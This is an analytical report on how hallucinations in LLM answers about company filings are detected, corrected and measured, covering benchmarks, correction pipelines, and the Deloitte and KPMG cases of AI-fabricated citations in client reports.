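In a sample of 300 rewritten claims, FinGround introduced a new error in 4.1%. In one example, a model's answer had a company's operating margin improving by 3.2 percentage points. FinGround changed this to 1.2, but the correct figure implied by the filing was 1.1. FinGround, like FLARE, doesn't check its rewrites. Recalculating the new figure would have exposed this mistake, if the 0.5% tolerance is a share of the correct value.

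The risk grows with the number of rewrites. If each rewrite independently has a 4.1% chance of introducing an error, the chance of at least one error in *n* rewrites is 1 − 0.959ⁿ. The last column gives the measured rates, with 95% ranges in brackets.

| Claims rewritten | Share of rewritten answers | Expected error rate | Measured error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 72% | 4.1% | 4.1% (2.1–6.8%) |
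| Two | 18% | 8.0% | 7.9% (3.2–14.1%) |
| Three (measured: three or more) | 10% | 11.8% | 14.3% (5.7–28.2%) |

About 6% of rewritten answers contain a new error, weighting each case by how common it is. FinGround rewrites something in roughly 38% of answers, so about 2% of all answers gain an error. For answers with three or more failed claims, rewriting the whole answer lowered the rate of new errors to 8.6%, but there were only about 30 such answers, so the drop could be chance.

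*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) shows in more detail how corrections go wrong. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions from memory, GPT-4.1 mini checked each claim against heart-disease guidelines, and GPT-5.4 rewrote answers with claims that failed. The researchers ran each of four search set-ups three times, producing 1,920 final answers. They then reviewed all 606 claims that had failed the first check.

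Only 284 of the 606 were real errors. The checker had misjudged 235 correct claims, while 50 claims agreed with some other source and 37 followed a different version of the guidelines. A false alarm matters more here than in a system that only flags errors, because the rewriting model is told to fix a claim that isn't wrong. It may make a true claim false, or weaken it until the checker no longer flags it. Corrections had introduced 17 (35%) of the 49 real errors the team counted in the final answers.

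The process still removed far more errors than it added. Masimov and colleagues report that 1.7% of final answers contained a genuine error, but that figure covers only claims the checker was still rejecting at the end. A doctor who reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the checker's verdicts also found mistakes in some of them. From this review, the team estimates that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, with a range of 0.7% to 6.7%. At that rate, the 1,920 answers would contain about 450 missed errors, or roughly one for every four answers.

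In the team's own test, about 7% of the FinGround detector's flags were wrong, compared with roughly half in the medical study. However, with a newer model that makes fewer errors, a larger share of the claims the detector sends for rewriting would already be correct.

One remedy is to leave an answer alone unless an edit is likely to help. *When Self-Verification Hurts* (2026) applies this rule to financial questions. Its system first runs trials to measure how often each kind of edit repairs a wrong answer and how often it damages a right one. In its simplest form, the calculation is

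expected gain = chance the draft is wrong × repair rate − chance it is right × damage rate

Suppose an edit repairs 60% of wrong drafts and damages 5% of right ones. If 10% of drafts are wrong, editing repairs 6% of all drafts and damages 4.5%, so it is worthwhile. If only 5% are wrong, it repairs 3% and damages 4.75%, so the system should keep the draft. The method also limits what an edit can change. If two values in a table are swapped, for instance, the edit may swap them back but not rewrite the sentence.

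*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, recommends that tests of revision report both how many claims gained support and how much supported content survived. A single hallucination rate can hide damage to correct content.

### The analyst pilot

For four weeks, 24 analysts at one financial firm used FinGround on 1,847 questions about 43 filings. They reported 27 errors it missed. That is 1.5% of the questions, but the paper gives a false negative rate of 3.8% without stating the denominator.

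If 27 is 3.8% of a total, that total is about 710. According to the paper's speed figures, about 38% of questions reach the rewriting stage, or about 702 of 1,847. The team may therefore have divided 27 by the number of questions whose answers FinGround rewrote. The total could also be the number of errors, with about 683 caught and 27 missed, which would fit the usual meaning of "false negative rate".

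Neither reading gives a reliable miss rate, because the 27 are only the errors that analysts noticed. On the second reading, FinGround would have caught 96% of all errors, more than the 90% in the team's own test. If it caught 90%, then it missed about 74 errors while catching 683, and the analysts noticed little more than a third of those it missed.

The pilot had no control group of analysts answering the same questions without FinGround, so the results can't show whether it saved time or reduced mistakes. The team describes them only as qualitative signals. They are more useful for guiding design. The analysts most valued explanations of the specific conflict, such as "Source says $4.2B but answer says $4.8B", and strongly preferred citations to a table cell, which they could check in seconds. Fifteen of the 27 missed errors were calculations that needed figures outside the retrieved passages.

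The models that wrote the test answers are also old. Besides GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the team tested answers from Llama 3 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on which the detector's F1 was about 88%, compared with 91% on GPT-4o. *NumTrace* (2026) audits figures written by Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, testing separately whether a number is correct, whether it refers to what the claim states, and whether an authoritative source backs it. FinGround's tests include no model of that generation, so its error rates may not carry over to newer models.

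### A model trained to edit

A firm can train one model to find and fix errors instead of running a pipeline. In *FRED*, Tan, Huang and Wu (2025) took correct answers from FinQA and TAT-QA and used other language models to insert errors. One inserted error changed a bond's due date from September 2018 to August 2008. They then trained Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter open model from Microsoft, on 36,000 examples to correct such errors. The trained model reads the source and the answer, labels each wrong phrase with its error type and writes the replacement beside it.

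Three other models graded the edited answers for agreement with the source, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Editor | Graded by GPT-4 Turbo | Graded by o3-mini | Graded by Llama Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 40.1 | 40.4 | 43.8 |
| OpenAI's o3 | 91.0 | 94.5 | 90.4 |
| Fine-tuned Phi-4 | 91.4 | 84.6 | 86.0 |

Answers edited by Phi-4 scored roughly twice as high as the unedited ones, a strong result for a model that a firm can run on its own hardware. Phi-4 beat o3 with only one grader, by 0.4 points. It was better than o3 at detecting whether an answer contained an error, with an F1 of 97.5% against 90.3%.

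However, the test errors came from the same process as the training errors, which gives the fine-tuned model an advantage it wouldn't have on mistakes models make by themselves. Even so, it missed 21% of the numerical errors. It also has no calculator, so to correct Norvale's gross margin it would have to produce 39.7% as text, just as the original model produced 41.7%. On a general dataset drawn from Wikipedia, all the editors the team tested tended to change text that was already right.

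### A ledger of facts and a program

*Neuro-Symbolic Financial Reasoning via Deterministic Fact Ledgers and Adversarial Low-Latency Hallucination Detector* (Agand, 2026) describes VeNRA, which is designed to prevent wrong calculations by not having the language model do arithmetic. Software converts each filing into a ledger, where every row holds a company, metric, value, unit, period and quotation from the source. Ordinary code reads the tables, and a language model proposes facts from the prose.

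The software adds a proposed fact to the ledger only if it can match the fact's quotation to the source and the name of the fact's metric shares enough words with the passage. In testing, it rejected 754 of 2,541 proposals. To answer a question, the language model writes a short Python program that uses values from the ledger, and the computer runs it. For Norvale, the program would be little more than (398 − 240) / 398.

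On 171 questions, exact-match accuracy rose from 39.2% (67 right answers) with ordinary RAG to 49.1% (84), and the share of answers containing a figure with no source fell from 4.1% (seven answers) to 1.2% (two). The ledger and the program work best together. Adding the improved retrieval without the program lowered accuracy to 37.4%, because the model handled the longer, denser prompt poorly, while the program without the ledger raised it only to 40.4%.

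Half the answers were still wrong, although Agand describes the aim as "zero-hallucination financial reasoning". The program subtracts correctly, but the model can choose a figure from the wrong row or year, and that figure still has a source. About 31% of the programs also failed on their first run.

To catch the remaining errors, Agand trained a small auditor model on correct answers and deliberately damaged copies of them. It outputs its verdict as a single token in about 0.14 seconds. Agand prompts it to assume that the arithmetic is right and to check only the choice of figures and the logic, because a model this small can't subtract large numbers reliably. The auditor caught 84% of naturally occurring errors, but it also rejected 18.5% of sound answers, which an analyst would then have to review.

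### Rewarding verified facts

Claims can also be checked during training, so that the finished model makes fewer errors without an extra step. Yin, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Financial Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Fine-Grained Knowledge Verification*, split each training answer into units of four parts: entity, metric, value and date. One unit would be "Norvale, gross margin, 39.7%, fiscal 2023". A larger model, Qwen3-32B, compares every unit with the retrieved documents, so nobody has to write reference answers. The features-as-rewards method by Prasad and colleagues also rewards single claims, but it uses the model's activations to check them.

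The first part of the reward falls as the number of wrong units rises:

faithfulness reward = *e*^(−η × number of wrong units)

Here η (eta) sets how steeply the reward falls, and a cap on the number of errors counted limits the penalty. With η at 0.5, an answer with no errors gets 1, an answer with one error gets 0.61 and an answer with two gets 0.37. A model could get the full reward by writing almost nothing, so the second part of the reward is 1 if the answer contains at least as many units as the original model's answer, and 0 otherwise. The final reward is the average of the two parts.

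On two sets of financial descriptions, the method raised Qwen3-8B's faithfulness score from 86.5 to 89.5 on the first and from 90.2 to 93.3 on the second. Llama 3.1 8B's scores rose by 3.6 and 1.6 points. GPT-4o graded the answers, giving 100 for a fully correct one, 60 for a partly correct one and 0 for one with significant errors. Training without the second reward produced nearly the same faithfulness on the first set, but Qwen3-8B's answers contained 12.0 facts on average instead of 13.5.

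The gains are modest and depend on Qwen3-32B's verdicts. If Qwen3-32B wrongly rejects a kind of claim that is usually true, training will teach the model to avoid such claims. The length reward also counts incorrect units, so it discourages short answers but not padding.

In 55% of the remaining errors, the model left out a date that the documents supplied. In another 28%, it gave the wrong date, often when converting a fiscal year to a calendar year. The other 17% were numerical errors, mainly from rounding. A missing date matters in finance because figures change from year to year. Norvale's gross margin was 39.7% in 2023 but not in 2022, and a reader who sees only "Gross margin was 39.7%" can't tell which year it describes.

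## How well detectors find errors in answers about company filings

A detector's usefulness depends partly on how many wrong answers there are to find. *FAITH* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models get figures from annual reports wrong. It hid one figure in a sentence from the part of the 10-K where managers discuss the year's results, then had models restore it. The models could see the tables from that part of the report (19 on average) and the sentences on either side.

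Financial experts confirmed that a reader could work out 300 of the hidden figures from this material. Three language models made the same judgement for another 2,406. The table gives the share each model got wrong.

| Model | 300 figures checked by experts | 2,406 figures checked by models |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.0% | 8.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.0% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.3% | 10.8% |
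| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.0% | 63.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.7% | 69.4% |

The larger set probably contains some unanswerable questions. In a trial, experts rejected 11 of the 287 figures that all three models had accepted as answerable. The same check removed figures on which the models disagreed, which are likely the harder ones. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

Qwen3-8B did much worse here than on FinQA, where it answered about 70% of questions correctly when it had only a short excerpt to read. Part of the difference comes from how answers were marked. The FinQA study accepted many answers with the wrong scale, while *FAITH* counts "$150" as an error if the report has "$150 million". Without scale errors, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on the larger set would have been 57.7% instead of 37.0%.

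Models also made errors in accounting logic. In one report, a fund bought 90% of a venture that paid $62.1 million for a shopping centre, and the models had to restore the price of the fund's stake. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 both answered $55.9 million, which is 90% of $62.1 million, but the venture had borrowed much of the money. A table listed the reporting company's share of the mortgage as $7.2 million and its ownership as 18.1%, which implies a total mortgage of about $40 million. That left about $22 million for the owners to put in, and 90% of that is close to the $20.2 million in the report. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro worked this out. Comparing the other two models' answers would not have exposed the error, even though the models come from different developers.

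Questions that span several filings are harder still. *Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 7,500 questions about 43 companies. Compared with questions about a single passage, accuracy fell by 14.35% when models had to compare companies and by 18.60% when they had to follow one company over several years. The models also invented comparisons and mixed up companies and years more often. Three of the tested models, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B, also marked the answers, and the last two had screened the questions. This makes rankings of the models doubtful, but it matters less for the drop in accuracy between tasks.

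Error rates can be higher in actual use than in tests. *K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a field test of a Korean financial chatbot that retrieves documents before it answers. Human assessors flagged 960 of 2,265 answers for problems of any kind. Specialists then examined 434 of the flagged answers and confirmed 224 as hallucinations. If the other flagged answers had the same hallucination rate, about 21.9% of all answers contained one. Of the 224 confirmed cases, 73 were invented details, 65 were answers to questions that the retrieved documents could not answer, and only 22 were wrong numbers.

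### PHANTOM and its long filings

*PHANTOM* (Ji, Seyler and colleagues, 2025) tests whether detectors can tell faithful answers about long filings from hallucinated ones. *Beyond Binary Detection* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) re-analyses the test and describes how the PHANTOM team built it. The team started with passages of about 500 tokens from four types of SEC filing: annual reports, reports of major events, proxy statements and summaries of mutual funds. For each question about a passage, Llama 3.3 70B wrote one faithful answer and one hallucinated answer. Human experts checked some of these examples.

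The team then surrounded each passage with real text from filings until the whole context was 2,000 to 30,000 tokens long. They put the passage at the beginning, in the middle or at the end. The question and answers stay the same, so the extra text must be the cause when a detector does worse on the longer versions. Ji and colleagues found that detection got worse as contexts grew, and that training open models on PHANTOM's examples helped.

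*PHANTOM (NeurIPS 2025)*, a summary on an accounting blog (Thrift, 2026), gives F1 scores for the short passages. Llama 3.3 70B scored highest, at 0.916, but it had also written the answers, so this score means little. Qwen3-30B scored 0.882 when it reasoned first, better than every closed model in the test, and 0.848 in a version that doesn't reason first. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did only slightly better than guessing. These figures are second-hand, so they are best treated as approximate.

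PHANTOM also covers a narrow range of errors. It classifies 81.3% of its hallucinated answers as misrepresentations of the source, 17.9% as unverifiable and 0.8% as contradictions.

### How much the length of an answer gives away

Chen and colleagues compared 15,443 pairs of answers from PHANTOM without running any detector. Hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words and faithful ones 35.0.

| Length in words | Hallucinated | Faithful |
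|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 28 | 1 |
| 25th percentile | 55 | 2 |
| Median | 67 | 25 |
| 75th percentile | 88 | 55 |

These percentiles show how well a program could detect hallucinations from answer length alone, without reading the filing. If it flags every answer of 28 words or more, it catches every hallucination, because none is shorter. It also passes at least half of the faithful answers, because their median length is 25 words. Its recall is therefore 100% and its precision at least 67%, which gives an F1 of at least 0.80.

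Qwen3-30B's 0.848 looks much less impressive beside that figure. The comparison is rough because the length data cover all context lengths, while Qwen's score covers only the short passages. It also doesn't show that Qwen used length. But a model trained on PHANTOM could easily learn to judge answers by their length, and some of the benefit of such training may come from this shortcut. A detector that relied on this shortcut would pass a short wrong answer such as "$412 million" and flag a long, correct explanation of why margins fell.

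Chen and colleagues also measured what share of an answer's three-word sequences appeared in the source. The median was 0.34 for hallucinated answers and 0.55 for faithful ones. A simple cut-off would still work badly, because the faithful answers fall into two groups. Many nearly quote the filing, with a share above 0.9, while others use less of its wording than most hallucinated answers. Chen and colleagues attribute the low group to loose paraphrase. Very short answers may also contribute, because a two-word answer contains no three-word sequences.

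### Which planted errors a detector missed

To get a wider range of errors, Chen and colleagues had a language model write nine kinds of false answer to each of 454 questions from PHANTOM. A separate check confirmed that 3,654 of the 4,085 usable attempts were hallucinations. A detector based on a language model then judged them.

| Type of error | Confirmed errors | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| PHANTOM's original style | 301 | 46.8% |
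| Reasoning error | 400 | 38.2% |
| Instruction drift | 396 | 28.5% |
| Unsupported inference | 454 | 26.4% |
| Reasoning hallucination | 453 | 23.6% |
| Wrong entity | 357 | 17.6% |
| Wrong date or period | 441 | 11.1% |
| Wrong number | 400 | 6.8% |
| Invented or misstated regulation | 452 | 5.3% |

The detector missed about 22% of the errors overall. It was good at catching wrong numbers, which matter most for a question like "What was revenue?", but bad at catching the faulty reasoning a model might produce when asked to explain a trend.

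Small edits were easier to catch than large rewrites. Answers with a wrong number or entity were about 50 words long and shared most of their wording with the correct answer. Those in PHANTOM's original style averaged nearly 90 words and shared much less of the wording. Within most types of wrong answer, the detector was also more likely to miss those that differed more from the correct one. This may be because a changed number directly contradicts a line in the filing, while a long answer surrounds its false claim with many true ones.

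Changing one word can change a figure by a lot, as when "Revenue was $398 million" becomes "Revenue was $900 million." Chen and colleagues don't report how far their wrong numbers were from the right ones, so the 6.8% may not apply to near misses like $412 million.

Context length made little difference. When Chen and colleagues split the errors into four groups by context length, the detector missed 19% to 24% of each group. This is hard to reconcile with PHANTOM's original finding. One possible explanation is that the detector's prompt contained the correct answer, which would have left the detector little need to search the filing.

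Errors were much harder to detect in answers to some questions than to others, whatever the type of error. The detector caught every confirmed error for 80 of the 454 questions and none for four. A firm that tests a detector on many answers to a few questions could therefore get a misleading result.

### A better score with the answer in the prompt

Chen and colleagues then rewrote the prompt so that the detector first decides whether an answer is hallucinated and then names the type. Accuracy rose from 80.2% to 95.6% on the first decision and from 44.7% to 56.1% on naming the type.

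With the new prompt, the detector judges each answer against the question, the filing and the correct answer, so its job is mostly to compare two short texts. A deployed system doesn't have the correct answer. The 95.6% therefore doesn't indicate how well a model can check a new answer against a 10-K.

The test also contains few sound answers. Every item began as an attempt to write a hallucination, and only the 431 failed attempts could count as sound. A program that flagged all 4,085 items would have been right on 3,654 of them, or 89%, which is better than the original detector and only about six points below the new one.

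Chen and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for either detector, and calculating one from their tables would be risky because the tables disagree in some places. For errors about dates and periods, for example, the original detector's accuracy is 100% in one table, but it misses 11.1% of them in another.

Finally, the new prompt was designed after studying the original detector's mistakes on the same items, so some of the improvement may not carry over to other items. A fairer test would remove the correct answer from the prompt, use new questions and include as many accurate answers as false ones.

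The new detector improved unevenly at naming error types. It correctly labelled 99% of the regulatory errors, but only 16% of the reasoning errors and 9% of the instruction drift. Some of these labels overlap so much that people might also disagree about which one applies. A firm could use the error type to choose a repair, such as redoing a calculation, but with labels that are only 56% accurate it would often choose the wrong repair.

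### Conversations and justified refusals

The test in *K-FinHallu* includes 404 sound answers and 404 hallucinated ones. Cho and colleagues had GPT-4o play both the customer and the assistant in conversations based on Korean financial documents. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash then inserted one error in each conversation, for example by changing a number or contradicting something the assistant had said earlier.

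Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best detector, with an F1 of 0.860, ahead of GPT-5 at 0.823 and GPT-4o at 0.733. Flagging every answer would give an F1 of 0.67, almost exactly what Llama 3.1 8B scored. Gemini caught 83.9% of the hallucinated answers, and its precision of 88.3% implies that it also flagged about 11% of the sound ones.

Half of the answers in this test are false, which is far more than in most real systems. The next table applies the same two rates to 1,000 answers at three error rates.

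| Share of answers that are wrong | Errors caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (the test) | 420 | 56 | 88% |
| 21.9% (the Korean chatbot) | 184 | 87 | 68% |
| 5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro on the expert-checked figures) | 42 | 106 | 28% |

In the last row, an analyst would investigate about 148 answers to find 42 errors, and another eight errors would go undetected. The calculation assumes that natural errors are as easy to catch as planted ones.

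The detectors did worst on refusals, which are correct when the retrieved documents don't contain the answer. The commercial models were good at spotting unjustified refusals, but they often flagged justified ones as errors too. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on refusals among the models without special training, but it classified only 68% of them correctly, compared with 94% of the faithful answers. If a firm's software rewrites every flagged answer, it may replace a correct "The filing does not give this figure" with a guess.

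Cho and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on similar planted errors, with short explanations of the correct label. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 75% on refusals and reached 89.6% across all answers, compared with 85.5% for GPT-5. Qwen3-8B had an advantage because the same process produced the errors in its training and test data. Misused financial terms remained difficult, and larger Qwen models were hardly better at catching them than small ones.

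### Detectors misled by faulty evidence

Even a careful detector can fail if its evidence is bad. Some financial systems extract facts from filings and store them in a knowledge graph, a database of short statements such as "Procter & Gamble – guides on – 4%, fiscal 2024". Kumar, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *FinReflectKG*, tested how such facts affect detectors. They used 755 questions and answers about 10-Ks. Human reviewers had accepted 513 of the answers as grounded in the filing and rejected 242. Each detector judged every answer twice, first with only the page from the filing and then with the extracted facts added. A language model had extracted the facts, and nobody had corrected them by hand.

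Kumar and colleagues measured the results with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that guesses or gives every answer the same verdict. With the extracted facts, the MCC of the best detector, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, fell from 0.505 to 0.205. The facts corrected 20 of its verdicts but made 93 correct ones wrong.

F1 fell only from 0.863 to 0.818 despite this collapse, because here it measures how well a detector recognises grounded answers, which are the majority. Calling every answer grounded would score 0.81, so 0.818 is barely better than having no detector.

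Much of the damage probably comes from how the researchers made the answers. The same Qwen model had written them from the page and a handful of extracted facts. A wrong fact could lead to a wrong answer and then appear to support that answer when the detector saw it. Suppose the graph lists revenue of $412 million for Norvale Tools, the invented company, but the page from its 10-K lists $398 million. The answer "$412 million" contradicts the page but matches the graph. Kumar and colleagues found that the language models tended to rely on the structured fact over the text. The most common errors in the facts involved dates and periods.

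A simpler detector's performance dropped less. It only measured how close the answer was in meaning to each line of the page, much as a RAG search does. Its MCC fell from 0.317 to 0.288, although it was weaker to begin with.

The labels should be treated with some caution because the reviewers were AI researchers and engineers, and only one of them judged each answer. Reviewers also had to reject an answer if it left out a unit given in the filing or if its supporting fact was wrong, so some rejected answers may have had the right figure. The drop still suggests that a firm should check a detector's results against the filing itself, even if its answering system works from an extracted database.

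### The same detector on a different test

A detector's score can depend heavily on which model planted the errors. In *K-FinHallu*, one kind of error was an answer that missed the point of the question. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 93% of these when GPT-4o had planted them but only 68% when Gemini 2.5 Flash had. GPT-4o tended to drift to a different topic, which is easy to notice, while Gemini 2.5 Flash substituted related information from the same document.

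The mix of errors also differs when models make them naturally, rather than having them planted. Cho and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash answer the 404 questions freely, and another model judged 282 of the 808 answers to be hallucinations. In 247 of these, the model had wrongly refused to answer or had answered when it should have refused. Only the other 35 contained the contradictions, invented details or irrelevant answers that make up most of the planted errors. The probes trained on FinQA were at least tested on natural errors.

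*Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how researchers test detectors, shows that a detector's score also depends on the unit of text that annotators mark. Suppose a model writes "Revenue rose to $412 million in fiscal 2023" and a detector highlights "412". One annotator may have marked just those digits, another "$412 million" and a third the whole sentence. In an example from the study, the score for the same prediction ranges from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether annotators marked characters, words, entities or sentences.

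Human annotators also disagree about where an error starts and ends. Belikova and Rykov took 154 texts that several people had annotated and compared each person's marks with the majority view of the others. F1 was 0.65 when they counted overlapping characters but only 0.29 when the marked passages had to match exactly. A detector with an exact-match F1 of 0.29 might therefore look useless even if it agrees with the annotators about as well as they agree with one another.

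Their proposed measure gives full credit for any passage the detector highlights that lies inside one the annotator marked. This avoids penalizing a detector for being more precise than the annotator, but it also gives full credit for highlighting too little. When they cut each marked passage down to a single character, the score was still 1.00. They recommend using the measure alongside others that count how much text overlaps.

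Wrong labels also limit what a test can show. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that noisy labels make detectors perform worse, and that simply asking a language model for a verdict is competitive with more elaborate methods. If 4% of the labels in a test are wrong, a perfect detector will appear to be wrong about 4% of the answers. A firm choosing between two detectors that score 95% and 96% on such a test would learn more from reading the answers on which they disagree than from the scores.

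## Errors that reached clients and what financial regulators require

If a detector misses an error, the firm's staff have the last chance to catch it before a client sees it. Staff at Deloitte and KPMG, both "Big Four" accounting firms, failed to do so in two well-documented cases. Deloitte was advising a government department and KPMG was publishing research on customer service, so neither case involved an audit, investment advice or a securities filing.

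### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired Deloitte to review the computer system that helps enforce the conditions on welfare payments. The final report, dated July 2025, had 237 pages and cost about US$290,000 (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*).

The department had agreed that Deloitte could use a language model to analyse the system's code. Deloitte's staff also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, an in-house tool running GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the report's citations. For the citations, they supplied the drafts and the complete source list. The firm described both tasks in a letter that Australia's Department of Finance later released.

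The finished report cited two books by Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor, that don't exist. They looked plausible because she had written blog posts with similar titles and a real book on the rule of law. An article credited to Carolyn Adams also appears to be invented. A fourth reference had the right author, journal and year but the wrong title. According to a journalist's enquiry, in emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, Deloitte had cited this article for a point about software architecture, though the article is an argument against excessive conditions on welfare. The summary of the court case contained a made-up quotation from the judgment.

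Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, found the errors. He knew Burton Crawford's field but had never heard of the book, and he thought its title sounded preposterous. The Australian Financial Review contacted the department and Deloitte on 22 August, seven weeks after the date on the report.

Deloitte wrote that its staff had been trained to compare AI output with source material and had reviewed this output before using it. Their review corrected some errors but missed others, and a second review after the newspaper's enquiry found more. A short program could have compared every finished citation with the source list that staff had put in the prompt. If the list was accurate, the program would have found the invented books without measuring the model's uncertainty. It would not have caught a citation of a real article that failed to support Deloitte's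 point.

Deloitte then told the Department of Finance that it had informed its client what caused the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the employment department, replied that Deloitte had apologised for the errors but never attributed them to AI. She asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of A$97,587.11, partly because the firm had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use.

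Deloitte agreed to repay that instalment, which was just over a fifth of the fee at the exchange rate of the time. It sent a corrected report on 26 September and maintained that the findings and recommendations still stood. In the new version, Deloitte disclosed the approved use of AI to analyse code. Its covering letter listed no disclosure about the citations.

### KPMG's paper on AI agents

KPMG's *Total Experience*, a paper from October 2025, describes how companies use AI to serve customers. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text and false citations, examined the paper's 45 references. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* classifies five as accurate and 28 as altered versions of real sources, usually with a paraphrased title. The other 12 were too vague to trace.

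GPTZero also judged whether each source it could trace supported KPMG's claim. Combining its two lists gives these counts:

| Citation | Supports the claim | Partly supports it | Does not support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Altered (28) | 11 | 5 | 12 |

Only one of the five accurate citations fully supported the claim beside it, while 11 of the altered citations did. A tool that checks only whether a source exists would therefore have passed some false claims and flagged some true ones. To find the false claims, someone had to open the source and compare it with the text, as in claim-level verification.

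Several errors credited a real company with using AI agents and cited a real source that didn't show this. KPMG cited a Microsoft article about the Dutch telecoms company KPN as evidence of AI agents, but the "agents" in the article were human employees. For a Japanese railway, the evidence was a press release from 2019, years before companies could buy such agents. GPTZero suspects that someone asked an AI research tool for examples of agentic AI and that the tool supplied them whether or not they existed.

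One of the false claims in KPMG's paper was that the bank UBS used agentic AI across investment advice, risk management and compliance monitoring. UBS told the Financial Times that this was "factually incorrect", according to Engadget's *A report on the benefits of AI*. The reference for the claim was one of the five that GPTZero accepted as real, but the cited article described no agentic behaviour.

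GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding false citations, and its strict standard counts a paraphrased title as a possible hallucination. The stronger evidence is that companies disputed KPMG's descriptions of them. Swiss Federal Railways called its description "not accurate", and Transport for London called its description "misleading", according to the International Accounting Bulletin. The Financial Times also verified GPTZero's findings. Constantin (2026), in *KPMG pulled its AI report*, reported the withdrawal on 13 June, more than seven months after publication.

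What went wrong inside KPMG is less clear. According to Engadget, the firm said it takes the accuracy of its publications seriously and was reviewing how this one came to be published. GPTZero suspects that nobody checked the citations or claims. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026), an entry in a public record of AI failures, treats the extent of AI's involvement as unconfirmed.

By the time KPMG withdrew the paper, trade publications and a Czech newspaper had repeated its claims, and GPTZero had found ChatGPT and Gemini citing it. Any system that checks answers against retrieved documents can miss errors that come from the documents themselves. If an analyst asks how UBS uses AI and the search returns KPMG's paper, the model can accurately repeat a false claim from it. A claim checker using the same paper would mark the answer as supported.

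### Cases closer to finance

Comparable public accounts from banks, brokers, investment advisers or securities filings are hard to find. The law firm KJK (2026) describes two cases from 2024 in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) alleged that the advisers Delphia and Global Predictions had made misleading statements about their own use of AI. Neither case was about a false statement that a model had written.

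The evidence from Hong Kong is weaker, because it makes AI errors in prospectuses plausible but doesn't identify a specific one. Bloomberg Law's *Hong Kong Scolds Banks Over Filing Shoddy IPO Applications* (2025) reported that the city's securities regulator and stock exchange wrote to investment banks in December 2025 about the declining quality of applications to list shares. A month later, the risk consultancy Steve Vickers and Associates warned in *SVA Successfully Call Risks Arising from a Surge in IPOs* that some parties had relied on AI to help draft prospectuses.

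The few public cases are a poor basis for judging how often these errors happen. Rudge could read Deloitte's report on a government website, and UBS could read what KPMG had published about it. Few people outside a bank see its memos to clients. If a memo gives the invented company Norvale Tools' revenue as $412 million instead of $398 million, the bank and the client can correct it privately, or neither may notice.

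### What finance staff report in surveys

Surveys can uncover some of these private errors, but only those that people noticed and are willing to admit. *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error* (Randall, 2026) describes a survey by Macabacus, which sells productivity software to finance teams. 62% of respondents believed that an AI-generated error had reached "a client or internal decision-maker" in the past year. The headline of the company's press release, *62% of financial services professionals say an AI-generated error has reached* (Macabacus, 2026), mentions only a client. An error that a manager saw in an internal draft would count towards the 62%, so the share who thought an error had reached a client could be much lower.

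Many of those respondents were also guessing. Randall writes that 46% of the 62% chose "probably, but no one noticed", which would mean that about 29% of all respondents suspected an unnoticed error and about 33% gave a firmer yes. If the 46% is a share of all respondents, only 16% gave a firmer yes. The other 38% of respondents were confident that no error had got through, but that is also hard to know.

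Macabacus surveyed its own users. The 75,000 figure is the number of users it could ask, not the number who responded, and those with AI errors to report may have been more likely to respond. The company's marketing chief used the results to argue that finance teams need more guardrails, so Macabacus has an interest in making the problem look large.

The survey's figures on checking at least describe things respondents could observe. 87% used AI daily or weekly to build financial models and client presentations, and 85% spent half an hour or more checking AI-generated work before it went to a client. Only 23% of firms had what Macabacus calls comprehensive guardrails: approved tools, accuracy checks, brand rules and a structured review process.

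*1 in 4 Execs Admit Financial Reporting AI Errors* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports a lower figure, with one in four executives saying that AI errors in financial reporting had reached external audiences. The two results don't conflict, because an error that reached only a manager counts in the other survey but not in this one. Neither survey measures what share of documents contain an error, since a firm that sent out one wrong footnote in a year would give the same answer as a firm that sent out a wrong figure every week.

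### Human review as the last safeguard

Crosman (2026) reports in *Another potential AI problem* that bank leaders have begun to worry about "automation complacency", in which reviewers stop noticing mistakes because the model is usually right. For example, if 1% of a model's figures are wrong and an analyst checks 50 a day, the analyst finds an error about once every two days. After a few weeks of seeing mostly correct figures, the analyst may be tempted to read them without opening the filings.

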